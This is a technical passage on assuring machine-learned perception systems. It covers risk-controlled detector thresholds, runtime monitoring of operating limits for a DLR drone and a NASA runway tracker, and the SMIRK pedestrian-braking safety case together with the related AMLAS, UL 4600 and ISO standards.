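Patel and Jung point out that errors in a rain signal use up part of the allowed risk. As an invented example, suppose a car recognises fog 90% of the time, and its detector misses 19% of objects in fog with the fog threshold and 40% with the clear-day threshold. The miss rate in fog is then 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 40% = 21.1%, which exceeds a 20% limit although both thresholds work as intended.

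One remedy is to group the calibration images by the estimator's output instead of the true weather. The images labelled as fog then include the estimator's mistakes, and the calibrated threshold allows for them. But the fog guarantee covers only images labelled as fog, so it doesn't protect the car during a long stretch of fog that the estimator mistakes for cloud.

The operator can also avoid the problem by always using the lowest of the separate thresholds. This meets the budget in every condition and needs no weather signal, but the false alarms accepted at night would then continue through the day. Patel and Jung tried a single threshold for near and far objects. It never exceeded the limit in their data, but it discarded more of the correct detections of nearby objects.

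Conditions also overlap. A rainy night counts as both rain and night, and five yes-or-no conditions already make 32 combinations, each of which needs its own calibration images. Aldirawi and Guo prove that an operator can calibrate for rain and for night separately, then keep any box that passes either threshold. On a rainy night, this means using the lower one. The budget then holds for rain as a whole and for night as a whole, though not necessarily for rainy nights. This rule keeps some unnecessary boxes. Calibrating the combined rule directly can reduce the number, but neither approach was always better in Aldirawi and Guo's experiments.

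Groups can also be defined by what an image contains. Sandireddy's detectors met a 5% miss target overall but missed between 8% and 9% of the images that showed only smoke, because images with flames were easier. Similarly, a road detector could meet its miss target in fog by finding most of the cars, yet still miss too many pedestrians. Setting a separate target for each class would prevent this, if there are enough labelled pedestrians in fog to calibrate a threshold for them.

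*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns which features make an image difficult and varies the threshold from image to image, without using named conditions. When used to mark polyps in medical images, the method found about 90% of the polyp area, as intended, and raised precision from 39.5% to 45.7%. It still assumes exchangeability, and it may not work on images from road cameras. Taylor and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a threshold for each road image, using its pixels, the pattern of scores or the detector's features. All three failed tests that the researchers had fixed in advance. They calculated that 87% to 91% of the apparent benefit of picking the best threshold for each image in hindsight was due to chance.

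### Borrowing images from other conditions

An operator may have thousands of labelled images from clear days and only a few from fog. Weighted versions of conformal risk control let the few count for more. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each image a weight equal to how much more common its kind is in use than in the calibration set. The condition becomes

(Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(τ) + w) / (Σᵢ wᵢ + w) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(τ) is the share of objects missed in calibration image i, wᵢ is that image's weight, and w is the weight of the new image.

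Suppose 2 of 100 calibration images are foggy, but fog makes up 20% of driving. Each foggy image gets a weight of 10, and each clear one a weight of about 0.82, so the weights add up to 100. For a new foggy image, the worst-case term is 10/110, or 9.1 percentage points of a 20% budget, compared with about 1 point without weights. Weighting therefore can't replace photographs of fog. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns more generally that a large difference between calibration and use may require a larger calibration sample.

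This version also assumes that images that look the same carry the same risk in both places. That assumption fails when a brown disc is a mine in one region and a jar lid in another. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that only a check against labelled data can catch such a change.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) lets the operator guess the weights, for instance by giving recent data more. The guarantee then loosens by a usually unknown amount that depends on how far the calibration data differ from the new case. In a simulation where the right answers changed abruptly twice, the ordinary method had a miss rate of 24.6%, above the limit of 20%. Reducing the weight of each example by 1% for every step back in time lowered the rate to 19.6%. However, the simulation supplied the true answer after every step. A survey team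 that checks the ground afterwards gets that information, but a car on the road never does.

### Who should choose λ

Every threshold implies a value of λ, even if nobody has calculated it. YOLOv8's usual default threshold of 0.25 corresponds to λ = 3 if the scores are calibrated, which means a miss is treated as three times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio when a miss means hitting a pedestrian and a false alarm means slowing down for a shadow.

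Doctors use the same arithmetic. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, or λ = 4. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that other patients and clinicians may choose differently. The patient can reasonably choose the threshold because he bears both harms. In a car, the passengers bear the needless braking, but a person the car fails to detect may be outside it and have no say in the threshold.

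In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows the danger of letting the developer alone decide the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. According to Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), which quotes the preliminary investigation report, the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on the human operator to step in. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had accepted a greater risk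 of not braking in exchange for fewer false alarms, although no detection threshold was at fault.

Patel and Jung say the vehicle manufacturer should choose the limit, because it knows how much of the car's total risk the detector may account for and how often each condition occurs. The detector's supplier can't know either. But the manufacturer also has an interest in a smooth ride, so a regulator or independent assessor should see the chosen λ and the reasons for it. A mine-clearance team could justify a far higher λ than a carmaker. If the team is willing to check up to 999 harmless boxes to avoid missing one mine, λ is 999 and the threshold is 0.1%.

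## Checking operating conditions in flight: a drone that detects people

Separate thresholds for fog and rain are of little use to a car that can't distinguish them. Other conditions are easier to measure. A drone's instruments already record its height, speed, tilt and position, so software can compare these with written limits and warn a pilot when the drone goes outside them. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, which they built and flew at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The drone's person detector missed 13% of the people in images taken within the limits, compared with 49% over all the flights.

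The detector is meant for air taxis. As the aircraft approaches its landing site, a downward-facing camera looks for people on the ground, and the landing can't begin if anyone is there.

### Writing the limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two sets of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component, often with stricter limits. The table gives both for the DLR drone.

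| Condition | Limits for the drone | Limits for the detector | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | satellite position and terrain map |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | flight controller |
| Camera angle from vertical | ±45° | ±10° | flight controller |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield | satellite position |
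| Light | daylight | none listed | image brightness, indirectly |
| Weather | good | none listed | other image statistics, indirectly |

The researchers set the detector's limits from the available training data and their own judgement. They planned to collect images from 20 to 50 metres, because people cover fewer pixels from higher up. They usually fly at up to 10 m/s, and early tests at those speeds gave clear images. The 10-degree tilt limit was an estimate of how far the drone tips when it speeds up or brakes. None of these limits was set where the miss rate was known to exceed a miss budget. To base the height limit on the miss rate, a team could fly over people in known positions at several heights and choose the greatest height that meets the budget.

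No instrument on the drone identifies the terrain, so the system has to infer it from the drone's position. The airfield has a fairly uniform background, while trees, streets and cars would make detection harder. A geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, can keep the drone over the airfield, but it can't detect whether the ground is covered in snow.

EASA's definition also allows the limit on one quantity to depend on another, which the DLR limits don't do. With a downward-facing camera, motion blur is roughly proportional to speed divided by height. At 10 m/s, blur is two and a half times as strong at 20 metres as at 50 metres, although the DLR limits allow both. A joint rule could cap speed divided by height at 0.25 per second, for example, which would allow 5 m/s at 20 metres and 10 m/s at 40 metres.

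### From a sentence to an alarm

The height limit starts as a sentence: the detector should work between 20 and 50 metres above the ground. The drone's satellite receiver measures altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software looks up the terrain elevation on a stored map and subtracts it:

height above ground = satellite altitude − terrain elevation

The rule is then

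20 m ≤ height above ground ≤ 50 m

Suppose satellite positioning puts the drone at an altitude of 230 metres and the terrain elevation is 175 metres (invented numbers). The drone is therefore 55 metres above the ground, which breaks the rule. RTLola, a program that checks rules against streams of sensor data, reports the violation. A "safety switch" treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if every check passes. In the researchers' design, when a check fails, a warning light comes on and the pilot sees how many images the system has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still has the live video and can look for people without the detector.

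The alarm's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the height measurement. For example, the map and the receiver must measure height from the same zero level, because the model surface can differ from sea level by tens of metres. That difference could be more than the 30-metre range the rule allows.

Another set of checks examines the image, and Dario and colleagues later adapted it for their runway detector. Its measures are brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, which describes how varied the grey levels are:

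H = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. With 256 possible levels, H ranges from 0 for an image with only one grey level to 8 for one that uses every level equally. Haze tends to lower H by reducing contrast.

Comparing each measure separately with the training images can overlook an unusual combination of ordinary values, so the DLR team also used the Mahalanobis distance d:

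d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the image's four values, μ is the average of those values across the training images, and S describes how they vary together. If bright training images were nearly always colourful, a bright image with little colour would have a large distance and could be rejected.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone 12 times along the same route over an airfield near Cochstedt in Germany. Mannequins took the place of people around two mock landing sites and a group of containers. The detector was YOLOv7-tiny, trained on a public set of aerial images and on recordings from earlier flights.

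| Flights | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the flight limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | vertical | yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | vertical | yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | vertical | no |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | vertical | no |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | vertical | no |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | tilted 45° | no |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | vertical | no |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | vertical, tape over the lens | yes |

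The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 mannequins. Over the whole sample, the detector's recall was 51% and its precision was 74%. For the sampled images taken within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, recall was 87% and precision was 96%.

As with KGFP, the gain came from setting aside images on which the detector did badly, not from finding more people. Torens and colleagues don't give a separate score for the discarded images, but the published figures constrain it:

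51% = s × 87% + (1 − s) × r

If half of the labelled mannequins appeared in images within the limits, recall outside the limits was only 15%. If a third did, it was 33%. The share can't have been more than about 59%, because recall outside the limits would then be negative. The 87% recall within the limits is therefore based on at most about 400 sightings, many of them probably of the same mannequins.

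The flights also don't show whether the limits are set correctly. The team flew at 40 and 80 metres but planned no flights in between, so the detector might work well at 60 metres or begin to fail at 45. The planned speeds were 5 and 15 m/s, and both fast flights were low. An operator therefore has no direct evidence for 10 m/s, although the ODD allows it. Light and weather stayed good throughout, so operators can't apply the 13% miss rate to dusk or rain.

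For the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. Any cut-off between those values would have perfectly separated this flight's readings from the rest. But the blur was severe, and the researchers looked for the difference after the flight. On the runway images, a similar monitor caught few of the errors under moderate frosted-glass blur.

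### What the drone does after an alarm

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that a monitor can detect a problem but can't determine how the system should respond. If a car's brakes weaken, for example, the car could brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Designers have to choose such responses in advance.

For the air taxi, Torens and colleagues suggest hovering and checking again, flying to another landing site, or handing control to a pilot. The software would also disable automatic landing. None of this happened automatically in the flight tests, because the monitor was not connected to the autopilot.

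The best response depends on which limit the drone has crossed. If it is too high or too fast, it can descend or slow down and start using the detector again. Hovering won't help if the lens is dirty, so the drone needs a pilot or a landing site that someone has checked.

The researchers give no times for these options, but an operator can estimate them. The numbers here are invented. A drone flying at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² takes five seconds and 25 metres to stop and hover. Reaching another site one kilometre away at that initial speed takes 100 seconds, and the battery must hold enough charge for the trip. A pilot may need only a few seconds to take over, but longer to study the video and decide whether the ground is clear.

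The warning has to come early enough for the response to finish before the drone crosses the limit:

warning distance = speed towards the limit × time the response needs

If the drone is climbing at 2 m/s and the pilot needs five seconds to respond, the warning must come at 40 metres, 10 metres below the limit.

The lower height limit causes a more basic problem, because every landing takes the drone below 20 metres. At a descent rate of 2 m/s, the last 20 metres take 10 seconds, during which someone could walk onto the landing site. Under the system's own rules, the detector's output can't be trusted during those 10 seconds. The operator would need a fence, a ground camera, a pilot watching the video, or a detector trained and tested at lower heights.

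Needless alarms are safer than misses here, but they still carry risk. Torens and colleagues note that an air taxi wrongly turned away from a landing site is safe only while it has somewhere else to land. Many false detections at once could close several sites, and an attacker might cause them.

A drone flying close to a limit can also trigger repeated alarms. If its measured height wavers between 49.8 and 50.2 metres, a system with a single limit at 50 metres will keep switching between accepting and rejecting the detector's output, which engineers call chattering. A common remedy is to use two limits. The system might reject the output above 50 metres and accept it again only after the drone has stayed below 45 metres for five seconds. This prevents rapid switching, but the system also rejects some usable output while it waits.

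A stricter design would keep the detector off for the rest of the flight, but Torens and colleagues warn that the detector would then rarely be available if the drone often left its limits. They also discuss ASTM F3269, an industry standard under which a simpler, verified monitor can switch control from a complex function to a trusted backup. The standard leaves designers to decide when and how to switch.

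The response can also come in stages. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an aircraft taxiing system with three modes: normal, slow and halt. One aim is to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway, which can themselves be hazardous.

### NASA's runway-centreline system

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) studies a network that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. It doesn't detect objects. All the tests took place in a flight simulator.

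Each simulated run took about three minutes, so the researchers couldn't try every combination of conditions. Their software built a statistical model of the results so far and used it to choose new runs in conditions where the system seemed close to failing. The researchers took many of the runtime monitor's limits from these results.

One of the limits concerns the time of day. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 am. It worked adequately in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm. By 3 pm, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. The monitor therefore allows operation only when

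09:00 < local time < 14:30

This still includes half an hour after the decline began. Clock time is also only a proxy for the sun's position. A limit found on one date and runway could be wrong in another season, or on a runway facing another way, because the shadow would fall elsewhere at the same hour.

Other rules include a duration. One covers an aircraft that is already too far to the right and still pointing right:

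alarm if (offset > θ and heading error > 0) throughout the last 10 seconds

Here θ is the largest permitted offset. Without the delay, brief errors would trigger alarms too often. The delay has to be short enough for the aircraft to correct its course before it leaves the runway.

The NASA monitor can also switch to another network, and it uses the conventional backup only if neither network is good enough. In simulations with dirt on the lens, one network did better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the other was less sensitive to where the dirt was. The monitor therefore selects the second network when it detects dirt in one of those parts. A rule limits how often it can switch, and a gradual changeover avoids sudden steering movements. He and Schumann don't report how much the switching improved the success rate.

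### Learning where the limits are

Simple ranges work poorly when the safe region has a complicated shape. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) proposed learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD, and tested the idea on autonomous driving. As Cheng and colleagues describe this kind of method, engineers run the system in simulation without examining its internal workings, and train a monitor, such as a decision tree, on the results. They then search for cases that the monitor gets wrong and run more simulations of similar cases.

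Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions instead. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The scores combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x scores near 1 if it is close to any recorded condition. Because the score falls gradually as x moves away from the recorded conditions, an operator can set a warning level above the cut-off for leaving the ODD.

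The researchers tested the method on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true limits they knew. With a cut-off meant to reject about 10% of conditions like those recorded, more than 99% of the conditions it accepted were within the true limits. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for one system and 46% for the other, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the permitted range. In service, many warnings would come in conditions the designers had intended to allow.

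The warning distance calculated earlier is simpler than a learned boundary for a drone approaching a height limit. A learned boundary is more useful when several conditions interact in ways that engineers can't easily write down.

### European guidance in 2026

The DLR and NASA teams both worked from EASA's guidance on machine learning, NASA from the 2021 version and DLR from the 2024 one. In the 2024 version, EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within both the specified ranges and the training distribution. Users must also be told of unsafe conditions in time to act. Torens and colleagues address selected objectives from the guidance and don't claim full compliance.

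They place their detector at Level 1, assistance to a person, because the pilot sees the image and decides what to do. The level depends on the design of the whole system, which could instead use the same detector to abort a landing automatically. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal situations.

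EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third edition of its guidance. It adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

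Developers therefore have detailed objectives, but the rules are not final. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting the objectives. A developer still has to justify a limit such as 50 metres with evidence.

### Failures within the limits

A drone can satisfy every rule in its ODD and still miss people. The flight with tape over the lens met the limits on height, speed and camera angle, and only the edge measure revealed the fault. Nobody would have noticed the afternoon shadow on NASA's runway either without tests at different hours.

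An ODD check may do little to reduce errors even when it works as designed. The runway detector tested by Dario and colleagues made errors on 20.2% of images. Their check on the aircraft's position and attitude rejected about a fifth of the images, but the detector still made errors on 19.6% of the rest, because the rejected images were hardly more difficult than the accepted ones. The DLR check helped far more, probably because the flights it excluded were much harder, with the camera at twice its usual height or tilted by 45 degrees. An operator can't assume a similar benefit for a drone that drifts slightly outside its limits.

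Deriving the limits from data doesn't solve this problem. Christensen and colleagues warn that unsafe conditions stay inside the ODD if they appear in the recorded data. They describe the derived ODD as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, which the next section explains.

Engineers can look for failures within the limits and then add rules to exclude the conditions that cause them, as NASA did for the afternoon. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a simulator that varies daylight, rain, snow and fog for this purpose. Simulated fog may not match real fog, so any limits found this way need checking in flight. Each new rule also reduces the time the detector is available. Monitors trained to predict misses could add another check, but they would also produce the false alarms described earlier.

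The 13% miss rate within the limits applies to individual images, but a landing aircraft takes many. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in three images would be about 0.2%, but someone in grey clothes on grey concrete may be hard to detect in every image. An operator should therefore measure misses per landing by placing mannequins in varied clothes and postures, flying complete approaches, and counting the approaches on which the detector never finds the mannequin. As with the mines, 59 independent approaches without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate per landing is below 5%.

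## The safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system

A drone operator with written limits, a tested detector and a planned fallback still needs a safety case, which sets out the argument that together they make the system safe enough to use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, a Swedish research system that brakes a car for pedestrians. They believe it was the first complete, open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and in good conditions. Its detector met most of its limits there, but the monitor that prevents needless braking also made the system miss one kind of pedestrian much more often.

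### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a human driver, who remains in charge of the car. Its radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time until a collision. If the estimate falls below four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the highest speed allowed, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds.

If the detector finds a pedestrian, a monitor called the safety cage checks whether the contents of the detector's bounding box resemble the training images. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

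The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to single-lane asphalt roads through open fields, with clear lane markings, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. It also requires clear weather, an overhead sun and clean sensors. The safety case therefore does not cover rain, dusk or a low winter sun.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

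SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with templates for the safety argument. The process has six stages and calls for 34 items of evidence.

1. **Scope.** Engineers state what the whole system must do to be safe and which part of that depends on the model. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
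2. **Model requirements.** They turn this into measurable limits on the model's errors.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain, then collect and check them. The SMIRK team generated images from 4,928 simulated scenes with eight pedestrian figures, and 100 scenes with shapes such as cones and cubes. Different figures appeared in the training, internal test and verification images.
4. **Training.** They train the model, record their decisions and run internal tests. The SMIRK team chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 to limit false alarms.
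5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on new data. For SMIRK, engineers from another company used 208,884 images.
6. **Deployment.** They test the model inside the complete system, record its known errors and show that the system can handle them.

Engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. They draw the safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. The top claim for SMIRK is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that the test data are sufficient. Each branch ends in evidence such as a test report.

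AMLAS covers models that learn from labelled data before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises argument templates because engineers have to fill them in and check them by hand. This may become unmanageable in a large system with several learned components.

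### From a hazard to a test result

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the researchers call ghost braking, the driver cannot intervene and the car behind may hit the vehicle.

The team required the component to identify pedestrians in all valid situations once the radar predicted a collision within four seconds. They then limited the miss rate to 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. The table compares this limit and three others with the verification results.

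| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False alarms per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false alarms, so the safety case depends on the monitor. With the monitor, both the false alarm rate and the miss rate stayed within their limits. However, the system passed the test on five-image sequences only because the test used a looser limit than the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The measured figure was 2.3%.

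The percentages for misses and identified pedestrians are shares of all images, including some with no pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the miss rate within 50 metres was 3.4% with the monitor.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of their limits from earlier research and an example in the AMLAS guidance. They don't calculate how many collisions a 7% miss rate would allow. Later work derives the limit from the harm. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, begins with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles:

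permitted miss rate per sign = permitted misses per 1,000 miles / signs met per 1,000 miles

Each sign appears in many frames, so engineers must also decide how many detections the car needs and at what distance. In one example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does the same for a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs at airports. An earlier safety assessment allowed misses to cause at most four failures in 10,000 flights. Allowing for an average of two signs per flight halves this to two in 10,000. The system collects 12 results for each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them are detections. Suppose it needs six, and misses are independent (both are assumptions made for this example). The chance of failing to confirm a sign is then

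Σ C(12, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹²⁻ʲ, for j from 7 to 12

where p is the miss rate per image and C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of 12. A miss rate of 12% per image gives a failure rate of about 1.6 in 10,000, which is within the target. If misses cluster, as they do in fog or when a sign is dirty, the same 12% would cause far more failures.

### A monitor that cancels braking

The safety cage is an out-of-distribution monitor. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the contents of a detection box into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. The network learned from the training images, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar objects less accurately. The monitor measures the difference:

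error = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an original pixel value, x′ᵢ is the rebuilt one and N is the number of values. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. After one rejection, it ignores that object in all later images. The monitor is inactive for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders.

A false alarm from SMIRK's monitor cancels emergency braking for a real person, whereas in a car that slows down when its monitor raises an alarm, a false alarm causes some delay. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier design that would have prompted the driver to take over when the monitor rejected an image. The published version leaves the driver in control but has no interface for warning them.

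Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false alarms from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, adding nine misses for every false alarm it removed. On these images, that trade-off is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least nine times as much harm as a miss. The ratio would differ on a real road, because only 3% of the test images lacked a pedestrian. Some of the original false alarms were real children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right.

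The extra misses fell very unevenly across the subgroups. The table gives miss rates at all distances, calculated from the published counts.

| Subgroup | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Male road worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Walking pedestrians | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Running pedestrians | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

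Children had the highest miss rate of the three figures, but 93% of those misses were beyond 80 metres, outside the required range. Borg and colleagues checked the children's results separately and found they met the limits.

The road worker is a more serious problem. He accounts for 92% of the misses that the monitor added, all of which were within 50 metres. Each simulated pedestrian appeared in the same set of scenes, so the published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all three pedestrians is well below it. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the road worker because of his clothing. The result is for one simulated pedestrian, not men or road workers in general, but it shows how a monitor can discard correct detections of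 kinds of people missing from the training data.

### The simulator runs

The team also tested the complete system in a simulated car. They listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance, starting point and direction, then picked 25 that together covered every pair of settings. These tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 runs, including four with the road worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had barely slowed when it hit her. In the other, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact. Both runs counted as passes because the criterion required SMIRK only to brake, not to prevent the collision.

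SMIRK never braked in 13 further runs with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The researchers repeated all 38 runs with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings and reported that the repeat runs also passed.

The 25 pedestrian runs were not a random sample of real encounters, and four used a pedestrian figure from the training images. Even a random sample of that size with the same results would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than 11% of encounters. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

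### Claims that depend on the conditions

Much of this evidence is no longer convincing if the conditions change. The table lists some of the assumptions behind SMIRK's argument and measurements that a real car could use to check them, though SMIRK does not make these checks.

| Claim | Assumption | Measurement that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its miss limit | Daylight, clear air, clean lens | Light sensor, wiper use, image sharpness |
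| The test figures represent real pedestrians | People look like the simulated figures | A rise in rejected boxes that people later confirm as pedestrians |
| The radar reports every person in the car's path | Real people reflect radar like the simulated ones | Pedestrians found by the camera but not the radar |
| The driver can brake after a miss | The driver is watching the road | Driver-facing camera |
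| Braking starts early enough | The road has good grip | Measured deceleration |

A normal reading means the test results may still apply but, as with the drone, it doesn't show that the detector is finding people. A bad reading is more decisive. If the light sensor indicates dusk, the car has left the ODD, so it should switch the function off and tell the driver.

SMIRK came close to having such a check. Its first monitor examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it couldn't distinguish cones from people because the background outweighed the small differences between them. The team switched to a monitor that examines only the detection box. This solved ghost braking, but the safety case has no tested way to recognise nightfall. A car could run both monitors, one to check the conditions and the other to check the object.

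### Safety performance indicators

A claim can also fail gradually, without any single reading showing it. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, addresses this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that an SPI links a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The claim can still be false if the threshold isn't crossed, because it can fail in a way that its SPI doesn't measure.

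Suppose a safety case allows one ghost braking event per 100,000 km, and a fleet drives 280,000 km a week (invented numbers). The fleet should then average at most 2.8 events a week. Nine events in one week would be strong evidence that the true rate is above the limit, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have nine or more in only about one week in 400. Engineers should record the time, place and weather of each event so that they can find patterns. If the events cluster on winter afternoons, for example, they could exclude low sun from the system's operational design domain (ODD) while they look for a remedy.

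UL 4600 requires both lagging and leading safety performance indicators (SPIs). Lagging SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading SPIs count warning signs. For a braking system, one leading SPI could be how often the detector first recognises a pedestrian less than four seconds before a predicted collision. Once the detector recognised the pedestrian in later images, the system could tell that it had missed them in earlier ones. People the system never detects would go uncounted unless someone checked a sample of the recordings.

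When a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause and may lower the speed limit, restrict where the cars drive, retrain the detector or ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues warn that this response may come too late, since a larger fleet meets more hazards while the analysis is under way. They propose further indicators to test the SPIs themselves. For example, if a collision happens and no leading SPI crossed its threshold beforehand, the set of SPIs is inadequate. They had not yet tested these proposals on a real fleet.

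The third and current edition of the standard (UL, 2023) assumes that no human supervises the driving, so it would not apply directly to a driver aid such as SMIRK. Engineers can still use SPIs for both kinds of system.

### What the ISO standards require after release

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector that works as designed but can't find people in fog. SMIRK's developers used a draft of the standard. In the final version, ISO (2022) added a clause requiring manufacturers to set up a field monitoring process for the period after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this includes checking whether the risk estimated at release was accurate. The 2022 edition is still current, though a revised version,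 ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

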